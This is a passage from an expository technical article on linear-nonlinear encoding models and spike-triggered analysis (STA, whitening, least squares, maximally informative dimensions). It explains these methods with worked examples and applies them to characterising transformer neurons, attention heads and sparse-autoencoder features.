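# Linear-nonlinear encoding models as a tool for characterizing language model components

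## Encoding models and the parts of a language model

An encoding model is a mathematical function that predicts how one unit of a larger system responds to an input. In neuroscience, the unit is usually a nerve cell, the input is a flickering image or a sound, and the response is the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, that the cell fires over the next few milliseconds. Neuroscientists have for decades used a simple family of encoding models called linear-nonlinear (LN) models, which take a weighted sum of the inputs and apply a fixed nonlinear function to it. The same mathematics applies to artificial networks, including language models, whose internal units turn vectors into numbers. Engineers use the term "system identification" for the general task of inferring a system's function from its recorded inputs and outputs.

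Research on language models has more often gone in the opposite direction, using decoding models, or probes, to predict properties of the input from the response. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), for example, trains classifiers on a model's internal vectors to recover a word's base form (*walk* from *walked*) and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. When a probe succeeds on fresh data, the vectors must contain the information in a form simple enough for the probe to extract, but the model may not use it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of brain computation. A probe's weights are also a poor guide to where the information is. In one of their examples, a voxel (a small cube of a brain scan) contains no information about the stimulus but receives a large negative weight, because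 it shares noise with an informative voxel and subtracting it removes some of that noise.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) applies both decoding and encoding to the speech model wav2vec2 and finds that they rank speaker and speech sounds differently. Probes identified the speaker from the model's internal vectors with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. For encoding, a regression predicted the vectors from descriptions of the speaker, the speech sounds, the acoustics, the words and the syntax, leaving out one description at a time. Leaving out the speech sounds worsened the prediction more than leaving out the speaker. In the top layers of a version tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still recover speech sounds even though they accounted for almost none of the variation in the vectors.

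Shen and colleagues chose their input properties in advance. An encoding model can also take raw numbers as input, such as pixel intensities or the vectors inside a network. It then maps inputs to outputs in the same direction as the computation it describes.

### The linear-nonlinear model

Write the input as a list of numbers s and the weights as a second list k of the same length. The LN model is

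r = f(k·s)

where k·s is the dot product k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + … . The list k is the filter, which neuroscientists also call the linear receptive field. The function f, the nonlinearity, takes the single number k·s and returns the response r. For a spiking cell r is an average count, since the same stimulus rarely draws exactly the same spikes twice.

Suppose a linear-nonlinear model has two input values, a filter k = (2, −1), and a nonlinearity that subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The input (3, 1) gives a weighted sum of 6 − 1 = 5 and a response of 4. The input (1, 4) gives 2 − 4 = −2 and a response of 0. The input (4, 3) differs from (3, 1) in both entries, but its sum is also 5 (8 − 3), so the response is the same. This illustrates the model's strong assumption that changing the input has no effect on the response if the weighted sum stays the same.

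The claim also makes the model easy to fit. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) considers a colour display with 256 pixels and a cell whose response depends on the last 15 frames. With three colours, the input and the filter each have 11,520 entries, but the nonlinearity is still a curve that fits on a small graph. Doubling every weight in k and halving the sensitivity of f changes no prediction, so the data determine the filter's direction but not its length, which is set by convention.

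A good fit supports only a claim about prediction. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, call such models functional because their parameters summarise the relation between stimulus and response, whereas the parameters of a biophysical model stand for things like synapses or ion channels. They apply this even to models whose stages copy the anatomy of a sensory pathway. Marmarelis (1972), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Transfer Functions for Certain Retinal Neuronal Systems*, made a similar distinction between functional identification, which finds what function a system computes, and structural identification, which finds how the system computes it. For example, a threshold in f might come from ion channels that open only above a certain voltage or from steady inhibition by a neighbouring cell, and the fitted curve could look the same in both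 cases.

A fitted model may also be unreliable for inputs outside the range used to fit it. The response curves that Chichilnisky measured in retinal cells got steeper as the stimulus grew stronger, but with still stronger stimuli such curves often level off, forming an S shape. A model fitted only to responses to weak stimuli would miss this ceiling.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates behavioural interpretability, which treats the whole model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and parameters. An encoding model of a single component falls somewhere between the two. The researcher records from inside the network but treats the component, and whatever lies between it and the chosen input, as a black box. The model's weights are all open to inspection and already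 give an exact account of the mechanism, but that account is not short.

### From the ear to the retina

The method began in hearing research. Rajan and Bialek (2012), in *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses*, trace it to Egbert de Boer and coworkers, who wanted to separate the inner ear's filtering of sound from the nonlinear step at which auditory nerve cells produce spikes. In *Triggered Correlation* (1968), De Boer and Kuyper worked out how to compute the correlation between two signals with an average-response computer, a laboratory instrument that averages a signal around timing pulses. Applied to a neuron, the procedure averages the stimulus just before each spike, and it is called reverse correlation because it works backward from the spike to the stimulus. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, note that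 the sum includes only the moments at which the cell fired. They also describe how Erich Sutter computed this sum in 1975 for a cell in the cat's visual cortex. He replayed the stimulus from tape and had each spike trigger an exposure on photographic film, which added the images together.

In a parallel line of work from engineering, Norbert Wiener proposed identifying an unknown system by its response to white noise, a random signal with equal power at all frequencies, because a long enough stretch of noise comes close to every possible input. Marmarelis found Wiener's formulation impractical and applied a version based on cross-correlation to the catfish retina. The ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, behaved like half-wave rectifiers, which pass signals of one sign and block the other. Wiener's scheme also includes terms for interactions between pairs and triples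 of inputs, but the computing time grows almost exponentially with the order of these terms. Chichilnisky fitted ganglion cells of the macaque retina with an LN model, which has only one filter and one curve, and estimated the filter from the average stimulus before a spike. Neuroscientists later used generalized linear models to include a cell's own recent spikes among the inputs. Deep networks have since improved considerably on these classical models, according to *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale*, but they are about as hard to interpret as the cell itself.

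### The components of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words: a common tokenizer, in an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model assigns each token a vector, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which has one vector x(t) at every token position t. Each layer adds to it:

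x(t) → x(t) + (attention output at t) + (feed-forward output at t)

Attention usually adds its output to the stream first, so the feed-forward block receives a stream that already includes it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Each block also rescales the stream before using it, and x(t) in the formulas for heads and neurons below means the rescaled vector.

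Attention heads move information between positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may at first include features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A head's output at position t is a weighted average over the current and earlier positions j:

h(t) = Σⱼ A(t, j) · O V x(j)

A(t, j) = exp(Q x(t) · K x(j) / √d) / Σᵢ exp(Q x(t) · K x(i) / √d)

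Q, K, V and O are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors Q x(t) and K x(j). Most models also build the distance between positions into the scores. The attention weights A(t, j) are positive and sum to 1 for each t. If the weights were fixed, the head would be a linear function of the stream. But they also depend on the stream, and the output multiplies them by V x(j), so one filter and one curve cannot reproduce a head in general.

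The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, processes each position separately through a hidden layer of neurons. A plain neuron has the activation

a = φ(w·x + b)

where w is its weight vector, b a constant and φ a fixed curve. The simplest choice of φ is the rectifier max(0, z), and smoother relatives of it are common. The neuron then adds a times an output vector of its own to the stream. With the constant folded into the curve, this is an LN model exactly, with filter w. Fitting one to the neuron's immediate input would therefore recover only what the weight file already contains, and the empirical question opens up when the input is something further away, such as the text.

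Many recent models use gated neurons instead:

a = φ(g·x) · (u·x)

A gated neuron has two weight vectors, g and u, and its activation on input x is φ(g·x)(u·x), where φ is a nonlinear function. If φ is the rectifier and g·x = 2, the activation is 6 when u·x = 3 and −6 when u·x = −3. Because the response depends on two directions in the input, an LN model with a single filter can only approximate a gated neuron, even on the neuron's immediate input.

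The remaining kind of component is one that researchers add afterwards. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property that Barez and colleagues discuss under the name polysemanticity, and many researchers have therefore turned to other units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the residual stream from a long list of features, of which only a few may be active at a time. In the standard form each sparse feature is a rectified projection of the stream:

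z = max(0, e·x + b)

with a learned direction e and offset b. A second set of vectors, one per feature, turns the active values back into an approximation of x. As a function of the stream a sparse feature is once more an LN model by construction. Whether it corresponds to anything that the language model uses is a separate matter, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that many such features may be non-causal or illusory.

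### Scoring a prediction

The usual score for an encoding model is the share of variance explained, R². If r is a recorded response, p the model's prediction for it and m the mean of all recorded responses, then

R² = 1 − Σ(r − p)² / Σ(r − m)²

Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and an encoding model predicts 0, 0, 1 and 3. The mean activation is 1, the squared deviations from it add up to 12, and the squared errors add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. A model that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a model with larger total squared error than that scores below 0.

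Researchers compute R² on held-out data, which was not used to fit the model, because a filter with 4,096 weights can normally reproduce 4,000 recorded responses exactly, even if the responses are random numbers. In cross-validation, they divide the recordings into segments, fit the model to all but one segment, test it on that segment, repeat this for each segment and average the scores. Text should be split by document, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and much of their wording, so a random split of tokens would put near-copies in both the fitting and the test data.

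Meyer and colleagues warn that a low R² in neuroscience can reflect either a poor model or noise, because a real cell's response varies between presentations of the same stimulus and even a perfect model cannot predict that variation. A trained language model produces the same activations from the same tokens, apart from rounding, so a low score points to the encoding model, its choice of inputs or a shortage of data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish generalisation to new measurements of the same stimuli, to new stimuli from the same population, and to stimuli from a different population. The first and easiest of these tests is uninformative for a deterministic network. A filter passes the hardest if, for example, it is fitted on news articles and also predicts a neuron's activation on computer code.

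### Why not just read the top examples?

Marmarelis wanted a predictive model partly because it could replace the animal in further experiments. This matters much less for a language model, which anyone with the weights can run again. Two of the thesis's other reasons still apply. A compact model summarises what a component does, and it helps researchers choose what to ask next about the structure behind it. To count as compact here, a model must be understandable to a person as well as short to write down, because a filter with 4,096 unlabelled weights may predict very well without helping a reader understand the component.

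An easier and very common practice is to run the language model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which a component is most active, and look for a shared theme. Suppose a neuron has the filter (2, −1) and the threshold of 1 from the earlier example, that the first input is 1 when the current word is "blue", and that the second is 1 when the passage is about music. The neuron's response to "blue" is 1 in a passage about paint and 0 in a passage about jazz. The top examples will all be about blue things, so a reader will label the neuron "blue". The reader will not see that music suppresses the response, because the passages that would show this have no activation and are left off the list.

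The list also omits moderate activations. If a neuron responds very strongly to one concept and fairly strongly to another, its top twenty passages may show only the first, even if the second accounts for most of its activity across ordinary text. A label such as "blue" also doesn't predict a numerical activation for any passage, so its error is hard to measure. The LN model predicts an activation for every passage, including those where the neuron is inactive, and R² on held-out text measures how accurate those predictions are.

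## How spike-triggered averaging recovers a filter

The spike-triggered average (STA) is the mean input that precedes a spike, minus the mean of all inputs. If a cell follows an LN model and the random inputs have a suitably symmetric distribution, the STA points in the same direction as the cell's filter for almost any nonlinearity f. An experimenter can therefore estimate thousands of filter weights by averaging, without knowing f, and plot f afterwards.

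### The procedure

The experimenter first presents random inputs. Chichilnisky used a flickering checkerboard and, for each frame, drew every square's red, green and blue intensities independently from a Gaussian distribution. The input s(t) lists the intensities in the frames just before time t, so consecutive inputs share all but one of their frames. The response r(t) is the number of spikes in time bin t.

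The next step is to collect the inputs that preceded spikes, average them (an input followed by two spikes counts twice) and subtract the mean s̄ of all inputs:

STA = Σₜ r(t) s(t) / Σₜ r(t) − s̄

The STA has as many entries as the input, so for a flickering checkerboard it is a short film. For one of Chichilnisky's macaque ganglion cells, the frame 45 milliseconds before a spike shows a bright spot with a faint dark ring around it. Frames more than about 200 milliseconds before the spike are uniform grey, because intensities that far back were uncorrelated with firing.

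The spike-triggered average (STA) divides by the sum of the responses. Language model components have graded activations, which may be negative, so this sum could be zero. The response-weighted average does not divide by it. It is the mean over t of r(t)(s(t) − s̄), and for spike counts it equals the STA times the mean count.

Correlations between inputs require a correction. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have Gaussian intensities with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and a cell with an exponential nonlinearity responds only to the first, so that k = (1, 0). The second pixel tends to be bright whenever the first one is, so it too is brighter than usual before a spike, and the STA is (1, 0.5). In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, spatial correlations in the stimuli broaden the STA of a simulated visual cell in the same way. To correct for this, the experimenter multiplies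 the STA by the inverse of the covariance matrix C, which holds the variances of the inputs and the covariances between them:

whitened STA = C⁻¹ · STA

In the example this gives (1, 0) again. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, whitening changes only the length of the STA.

The last step is to estimate the nonlinearity f. The experimenter projects every input, including those not followed by a spike, onto the estimated filter k̂, which gives one number x(t) = k̂·s(t) per time bin. Because the spike counts in individual bins are small, noisy whole numbers, Chichilnisky grouped bins with similar values of x and averaged the counts in each group. If 2,000 bins have x between 0.9 and 1.1, and the cell fired 300 spikes in them, the estimate of f(1) is 0.15 spikes per bin. For retinal ganglion cells, he then fitted a smooth curve α·G(βx + γ) to these averages, where G is the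 cumulative normal distribution, α the maximum firing rate, β the cell's sensitivity, and γ the drive it receives when there is no net stimulus.

Chichilnisky notes that it is sometimes important to estimate the filter and the curve from separate stretches of recording. Suppose a cell fires rarely and at random, independently of an input of 100 independent Gaussian entries. After 1,000 spikes, the STA will not be exactly zero. The inputs that preceded those spikes will lie, on average, about 0.3 standard deviations further along the STA than other inputs, because the STA was computed from them. A histogram from the same data would therefore show a rising curve for a cell with no tuning, whereas one from fresh data would be flat apart from noise.

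To test the finished model, Chichilnisky repeatedly showed the cells a new noise sequence. For one cell, the model predicted the response to the tenth repeat with a typical error of 0.384 spikes per bin, and the average of the nine earlier repeats had an error of 0.382. For a second cell, the model predicted about as well as the average of ten repeats, but averaging more repeats reduced the error to 0.465, compared with 0.499 for the model.

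### The mirror-image proof

Chichilnisky's proof requires a spherically symmetric input distribution, in which any two inputs of the same length are equally likely. Inputs with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and equal variance meet this requirement.

Take a filter k = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the input s = (2, 1). The mirror image of s across the line through k is

s* = 2(k·s)k − s = (0.4, 2.2)

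Both inputs have a squared length of 5, so they are equally likely. Both also have a weighted sum of 2, so an LN cell has the same average response to each. They therefore have equal weight in the STA, and their average, (1.2, 1.6), is 2k. Every input off the line has such a partner, so the STA is a multiple of k. The same reflection works in any number of dimensions.

The nonlinearity f only determines how much weight each pair receives. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, points out that f need not be smooth or even continuous. But the mean of k·s before a spike must differ from its overall mean, or the pairs cancel each other. A curve that rises with k·s meets this condition, but f(x) = x² does not, because the inputs s and −s then produce the same response. In *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), the STA for a simulated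 unit of this kind had a correlation of only 0.061 with the true filter.

Many experimenters use black-and-white noise, in which each pixel takes one of two values. This distribution is not spherically symmetric, but Chichilnisky notes that the STA still works for cells whose responses are exactly linear or half-wave rectified. The rectified case follows from writing

max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The second term is the same for s and −s, so it contributes nothing to the average if those two inputs are equally likely. The first term is linear and contributes Ck/2, which whitening turns into a multiple of k. The same argument applies to a rectified neuron in a language model if each input is as likely as its negative and the neuron's constant b is zero.

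### Gaussian inputs

For Gaussian inputs, an algebraic proof also gives the length of the STA as well as its direction. The earliest version Paninski found is in Bussgang's 1952 paper on communication signals, *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals*. Bussgang's theorem states that if one of two Gaussian signals passes through a device that distorts its amplitude, their cross-correlation changes only by a constant factor, however severe the distortion. Bussgang suggested clipping one signal to two levels, so that a correlating circuit would only have to switch the other signal on and off instead of multiplying the two. Spike-triggered averaging is similar, in that the spikes determine which inputs are included in the average.

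In an LN cell, the theorem's two signals are a single input entry sᵢ and the weighted sum k·s, which the nonlinearity f distorts. The covariance of sᵢ with f(k·s) is its covariance with k·s times a constant that is the same for every i. If the entries are independent with variance 1, the covariance of sᵢ with k·s is kᵢ. The averages therefore equal the filter times that constant.

Stein's lemma gives the constant. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix C,

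E[s f(k·s)] = C k E[f′(k·s)]

where E means the average over inputs and f′ is the slope of f. The proof starts with a single standard Gaussian variable z. Its density p(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) has the derivative −z p(z), so integration by parts gives

E[z f(z)] = ∫ z f(z) p(z) dz = ∫ f′(z) p(z) dz = E[f′(z)]

as long as f does not grow so fast that the terms at infinity matter. With many inputs, let x = k·s and let v be the variance of x. Among all Gaussian inputs that share a value of x, the mean input is (Ck/v)x. Hence E[s f(x)] = (Ck/v) E[x f(x)]. The one-variable result, rescaled to variance v, turns E[x f(x)] into v E[f′(x)], and v cancels. Repeating the integration by parts produces quadratic and higher terms, which can serve to approximate a feed-forward block by a polynomial.

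Dividing by the mean response turns the lemma into a formula for the STA:

STA = C k E[f′(k·s)] / E[f(k·s)]

Consider an example with two independent standard Gaussian inputs, so that C is the identity matrix, and the same filter k = (0.6, 0.8). If f is the exponential function, its slope equals its value, so the ratio of average slope to mean response is 1 and the STA is k itself. If the cell instead fires one spike whenever k·s exceeds 1 and is otherwise silent, its mean response is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1, which is 0.159. This f is flat except for a jump of height 1 at k·s = 1, so its average slope is the Gaussian density at that point, 0.242. The ratio is 1.525, and the STA is about (0.92, 1.22). The table adds a rectifier, for which Bussgang had already calculated the constant 0.5.

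| Nonlinearity f(x) | Mean response E[f] | Mean slope E[f′] | STA | Least-squares weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | 1.649 | 1.649 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.99, 1.32) |
| 1 if x > 1, otherwise 0 | 0.159 | 0.242 | (0.92, 1.22) | (0.15, 0.19) |
| max(0, x) | 0.399 | 0.500 | (0.75, 1.00) | (0.30, 0.40) |

In every row the second weight is four-thirds of the first, apart from rounding. The nonlinearity affects only the weight vector's length, which is a matter of convention.

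### Correlated inputs and least squares

Whitening extends the mirror-image proof to elliptical distributions. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) explains that these result from stretching or compressing a spherical distribution along some directions. Correlated Gaussian inputs are the most familiar example.

We can write the input as s = My, where y has a spherical distribution with variance 1 in every direction and M is the matrix that stretches it. The covariance matrix of s is then C = MMᵀ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Since k·s = (Mᵀk)·y, the cell is also an LN cell with respect to y, with the filter Mᵀk. By the mirror-image argument, the mean of y before a spike is a multiple of Mᵀk. The mean of s before a spike is M times that, a multiple of MMᵀk = Ck, so multiplying it by C⁻¹ gives a multiple of k. Paninski proves that with enough data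 the whitened STA converges on the filter's direction for any elliptical distribution, provided again that the spikes shift the mean along k. For any distribution without this symmetry, some nonlinearity makes the whitened STA converge on a wrong direction.

The whitened STA is also ordinary linear regression under another name. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of (r(t) − k·s(t))² over all time bins, after subtracting the mean from the inputs. The solution is

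k̂ = (SᵀS)⁻¹ Sᵀr

where each row of S is one input and r is the list of responses. Divided by the number of time bins, SᵀS is the covariance matrix C and Sᵀr is the response-weighted average. The least-squares weights are therefore the whitened STA times the mean response, as the table's last column shows. A straight line is a poor description of a cell with a threshold, since it predicts negative spike counts for many inputs. Its weights nevertheless point in exactly the right direction if the inputs are Gaussian.

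### How much data the estimate needs

These proofs assume unlimited data. For a finite recording with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, Paninski derives the typical angle, in radians, between the STA and the true filter:

error ≈ (σ / |m|) · √(D − 1) / √N

Suppose the input s has D components, each with standard deviation σ, and the filter k is scaled to length 1. The inputs before a spike still vary at random in the D − 1 directions perpendicular to k. Averaging over N spikes reduces the standard deviation in each of these directions to about σ/√N, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total error of the spike-triggered average (STA) perpendicular to k is about σ√(D − 1)/√N. The STA's length along k is |m|, where m is the mean of k·s before a spike. When the angle between the STA and k is small, it is approximately the ratio of these two lengths, σ√(D − 1)/(|m|√N) radians.

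For the cell with a threshold at 1, σ is 1 and m is 1.525. With 100 inputs, the error is about 12 degrees after 1,000 spikes and just under 4 degrees after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many spikes, and doubling the number of inputs takes about twice as many for the same accuracy. A display with 11,520 input entries, Chichilnisky's example, would need roughly half a million spikes to bring the error below 6 degrees. The shift m matters as much as the amount of data. A cell that responds almost equally to an input and its opposite has a small m, so the STA may be useless at any realistic recording length.

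Whitening can greatly amplify noise. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. C⁻¹ multiplies the STA's component along the second direction by 100, noise included, and the estimated weight there is about ten times as noisy as the weight along the first. The regression then overfits. Meyer and colleagues describe how, with many dimensions and little data, chance alignments between input and response look just like real tuning.

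The standard remedy is to add a penalty to the least-squares criterion. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which replaces C⁻¹ by (C + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier along the low-variance direction drops from 100 to about 9, while the other multiplier drops only from 1 to 0.91. The noise along the low-variance direction shrinks by a factor of 11, but so does any real part of the filter along that direction. Ridge regression therefore reduces noise but introduces a systematic error. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation.

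A smoothness penalty instead adds a term that grows with the differences between neighbouring weights, such as λ Σᵢ (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ)². It suits a retinal cell because adjacent pixels and successive moments usually have similar effects, so isolated peaks in the estimated filter are probably noise. Some of the methods that Meyer and colleagues list estimate how much to smooth from the recording. For a language model, a smoothness penalty could make sense across token positions, which have an order. The coordinates of a residual stream vector have no meaningful order, so the penalty does not suit them, but ridge regression still applies.

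### Regression with an unknown curve

Statisticians reached the same result by studying regression. They call an LN model a single-index model and its nonlinearity a link function. In *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (1991), Duan and Li credit David Brillinger's papers of 1977 and 1982 with showing that least squares finds the direction of the filter even if the link function is unknown and nonlinear. *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (2017) derives this for Gaussian inputs from Stein's lemma, and *Functional linear and single-index models* (2022) extends it to inputs that are curves instead of lists of numbers.

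The condition on the inputs is somewhat weaker than elliptical symmetry. Among all inputs with the same value of β·x, the average of any other weighted sum b·x must be a linear function of β·x. Geometrically, the centres of slices through the input cloud perpendicular to β must lie on a straight line. Elliptical distributions satisfy this for every β, which is useful because β is not known in advance. If the condition fails, least squares may give a wrong direction, and Duan and Li derive a bound on the error.

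Li and Duan (1989) show in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* that the result holds not only for least squares but for any method that minimises an average loss L(a + b·x, y), such as logistic regression, as long as the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in its first argument and its expected value has a proper minimum. Their argument replaces b·x, for any candidate weights b, with its mean among all inputs that have the same β·x. This cannot increase the expected loss, because y depends on the inputs only through β·x and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. By the condition on the inputs, the mean is a constant plus a multiple of β·x, so for every candidate, some weights along β do at least as well. A researcher who fits a logistic curve to a cell with a different nonlinearity will therefore still recover the right filter direction from enough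 Gaussian data, although the predicted responses will be wrong.

Not knowing the link function doesn't slow the estimate's convergence much, either. According to *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016), the linear estimator's error for standard Gaussian inputs is of order √(d/n), where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of observations. A regression would achieve the same rate if the link function were a straight line.

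## When the spike-triggered average misleads, and the estimators that correct it

The guarantees for spike-triggered averaging assume elliptically distributed inputs, a single filter, and a response that depends only on the current input. The weighted sum must also have a different mean when the cell spikes than it has overall. Even then, the guarantees describe the limit of unlimited data. Laboratory noise can meet the condition on the inputs, but photographs, speech and text do not, and many cells violate the conditions on the response whatever the stimulus.

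### Inputs that are not elliptical

Suppose a unit in a language model is active when both "New" and "York" have appeared in a passage. Three inputs record whether "New", "York" and "Manhattan" are present (1) or absent (0). "New" and "York" each appear in half of the passages, independently of each other, so the unit is active in a quarter of them. The "Manhattan" input has no effect on the unit, but the word appears in 90% of the passages where the unit is active and 10% of those where it is silent.

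"New" is present in all the passages that activate the unit and in half of all passages, so its weight in the STA is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "York" gets the same weight. "Manhattan" is present in 90% of the activating passages and 10% of the others, or 30% of all passages, so its weight is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The STA is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), with the largest weight on "Manhattan", even though that word has no direct effect on the unit.

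Whitening does not fix this. The three inputs have variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.21, and "Manhattan" has a covariance of 0.10 with each of the other words. Their covariances with the unit's output are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.15. The least-squares weights are therefore about (0.35, 0.35, 0.38), and "Manhattan" still has the largest weight.

This happens because least squares fits a straight line. The best linear prediction from "New" and "York" alone is 0.5 for each word present, minus 0.25, which is 0.25 too low when both words are present. "Manhattan" is common only in those passages, so a positive weight on it makes up part of the shortfall. In the regression theorem's terms, the centres of the slices through the input cloud do not lie on a straight line, because the mean of "Manhattan" is 0.1 in passages with neither word, 0.1 with one and 0.9 with both.

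An LN model that adds up "New" and "York", ignores "Manhattan" and applies a threshold at 1.5 fits the unit exactly. No threshold on the least-squares sum can do this, because the sum is 0.69 for a passage with only "New" and "York", where the unit is active, and 0.73 for a passage with only "New" and "Manhattan", where it is silent. The best threshold lies above 0.73 and misses a tenth of the unit's activations. On text that never mentions Manhattan, the same model would miss every activation.

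The STA can mislead even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, simulated a rectified cell with the filter (0.3, −0.15) and drew its inputs independently from an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. When the mean is subtracted from the inputs, the STA points along (0.3, −0.05), which understates the second weight by a factor of almost three. Whitening does not correct this error, because the inputs are already uncorrelated. With independent inputs, the STA does give zero weight to any input the cell ignores, but the other weights can be out of proportion.

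Their remedy weights each input by the response it evoked, as before, divided by how common the input is among inputs of the same length. In the example with words, if we code presence as 1 and absence as −1, all eight combinations have the same length and should count equally. Passages with "New" and "York" but no "Manhattan" make up 2.5% of the text instead of an eighth, so each counts five times. After this correction, "Manhattan" is as common among the activating passages as elsewhere, so its weight is zero.

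Lesica and colleagues tested the correction on 10 ganglion cells of the salamander retina, using a recorded sequence of natural light intensities. On a new stretch of the sequence, the corrected filters predicted responses 5% better on average, and up to 13% better, than filters corrected only for correlations. This gain is modest. The method also gets harder to use as the number of inputs grows, because it requires estimating how probable each input is. Rare inputs receive very large weights, which the researchers had to cap.

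The error can be much larger with natural scenes. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek showed 30-by-30-pixel patches of black-and-white photographs to a simulated simple cell, a visual cortex cell that responds to a bar or edge at one place and angle. The cell had one filter and fired when its weighted sum of the pixels, plus random noise, exceeded 1.84 standard deviations. They computed the STA from the exact firing probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. After whitening, the STA's overlap with the true filter was only 0.14, where 1 means the same direction, so the two were about 82 degrees apart.

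Two variations on the simulation show that the error requires both a non-Gaussian input and a nonlinear response. In the first, Gaussian noise with the same covariances replaced the photographs, and whitening recovered the filter, so correlations alone do not explain the error. The second kept the photographs but added enough noise to the cell to smooth its threshold into a nearly linear response, and whitening again recovered the filter.

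### Maximally informative dimensions

The method that Sharpee, Rust and Bialek propose makes no assumption about the distribution of the inputs. For any candidate direction v, it projects all inputs onto v and compares two histograms of the result x = v·s: one for all inputs and one for the inputs that preceded spikes. The best direction is the one where they differ most, according to

I(v) = Σₓ P(x | spike) log₂ [P(x | spike) / P(x)]

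This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it equals the information, in bits, that a single spike carries about x. Directions that maximize it are called maximally informative dimensions (MID).

For the unit that detects "New York", setting v to "New" alone gives I(v) = log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, because the word is present in all activating passages and half of all passages. "Manhattan" alone gives 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.7), or about 1.15 bits, which is more than either word the unit reads gives alone. The sum of "New" and "York" gives log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. No direction can score higher, because a deterministic unit that is active on a quarter of its inputs provides exactly 2 bits per activation. For a noisy cell, the experimenter has to estimate this ceiling by repeating a stimulus many times.

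The example also shows a weakness of MID with discrete inputs such as words. The least-squares sum (0.35, 0.35, 0.38) never takes the same value for an activating and a non-activating passage. With narrow enough histogram bins, this direction also scores 2 bits, with a nonlinearity that rises, falls and rises again. Requiring the nonlinearity to only rise would rule this direction out.

MID looks unlike ordinary model fitting, but Meyer and colleagues explain that in its usual form it is a maximum likelihood method, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. Suppose that Nᵦ inputs fall into bin b of the histogram and that nᵦ spikes follow them. An LN model with Poisson spike counts and a freely chosen rate fᵦ in each bin has the log-likelihood

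Σᵦ (nᵦ ln fᵦ − Nᵦ fᵦ)

apart from a term that does not depend on the model. The best rate for each bin is the observed one, nᵦ/Nᵦ. Substituting it gives

n ln 2 · I(v) + n ln(n/N) − n

where n is the total number of spikes and N the total number of inputs. Only the first term depends on v, so the most informative direction is also the most likely one.

MID therefore inherits the Poisson assumption. In a Poisson model, the absence of a spike is informative only through the average rate, which suits a cell that is usually silent. Meyer and colleagues simulated a cell that fires at most once per time bin, with 5,000 inputs spread around a ring. A Poisson fit recovered the filter when the cell fired in 20% of the bins but failed when it fired in 80%. A model with two possible outcomes per bin recovered the filter in both cases.

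Unlike the STA, MID requires a search. I(v) can have many local maxima, and a search that only accepts increases in I(v) will stop at the first one it reaches. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step that lowers I(v), but does so less often as the search goes on. Other researchers restart the search from several directions and keep the best result. Neither method is guaranteed to find the global maximum.

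With about 50,000 spikes from the simulated simple cell, the MID estimate had an overlap of 0.92 with the true filter, which is an angle of about 23 degrees. The cell fired in about one frame in twenty, so collecting those spikes took about a million image patches. The expected error is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of spikes. A simulated auditory cell, whose filter covered 500 sound samples, received recordings of English and Russian prose. The STAs for the two languages differed from each other and from the true filter, while the MID estimates nearly matched it in both languages.

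### When the average is zero

Some cells respond to the size of a weighted sum but not its sign, so their STA is zero. Complex cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to a bar at a certain angle whether it is lighter or darker than its surroundings.

Spike-triggered covariance (STC) looks instead for directions in which spikes change the variance of the inputs. The procedure has four steps:

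1. Collect the inputs that preceded spikes and compute their covariance matrix.
2. Subtract the covariance matrix of all inputs.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the difference, which are the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning them. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue.
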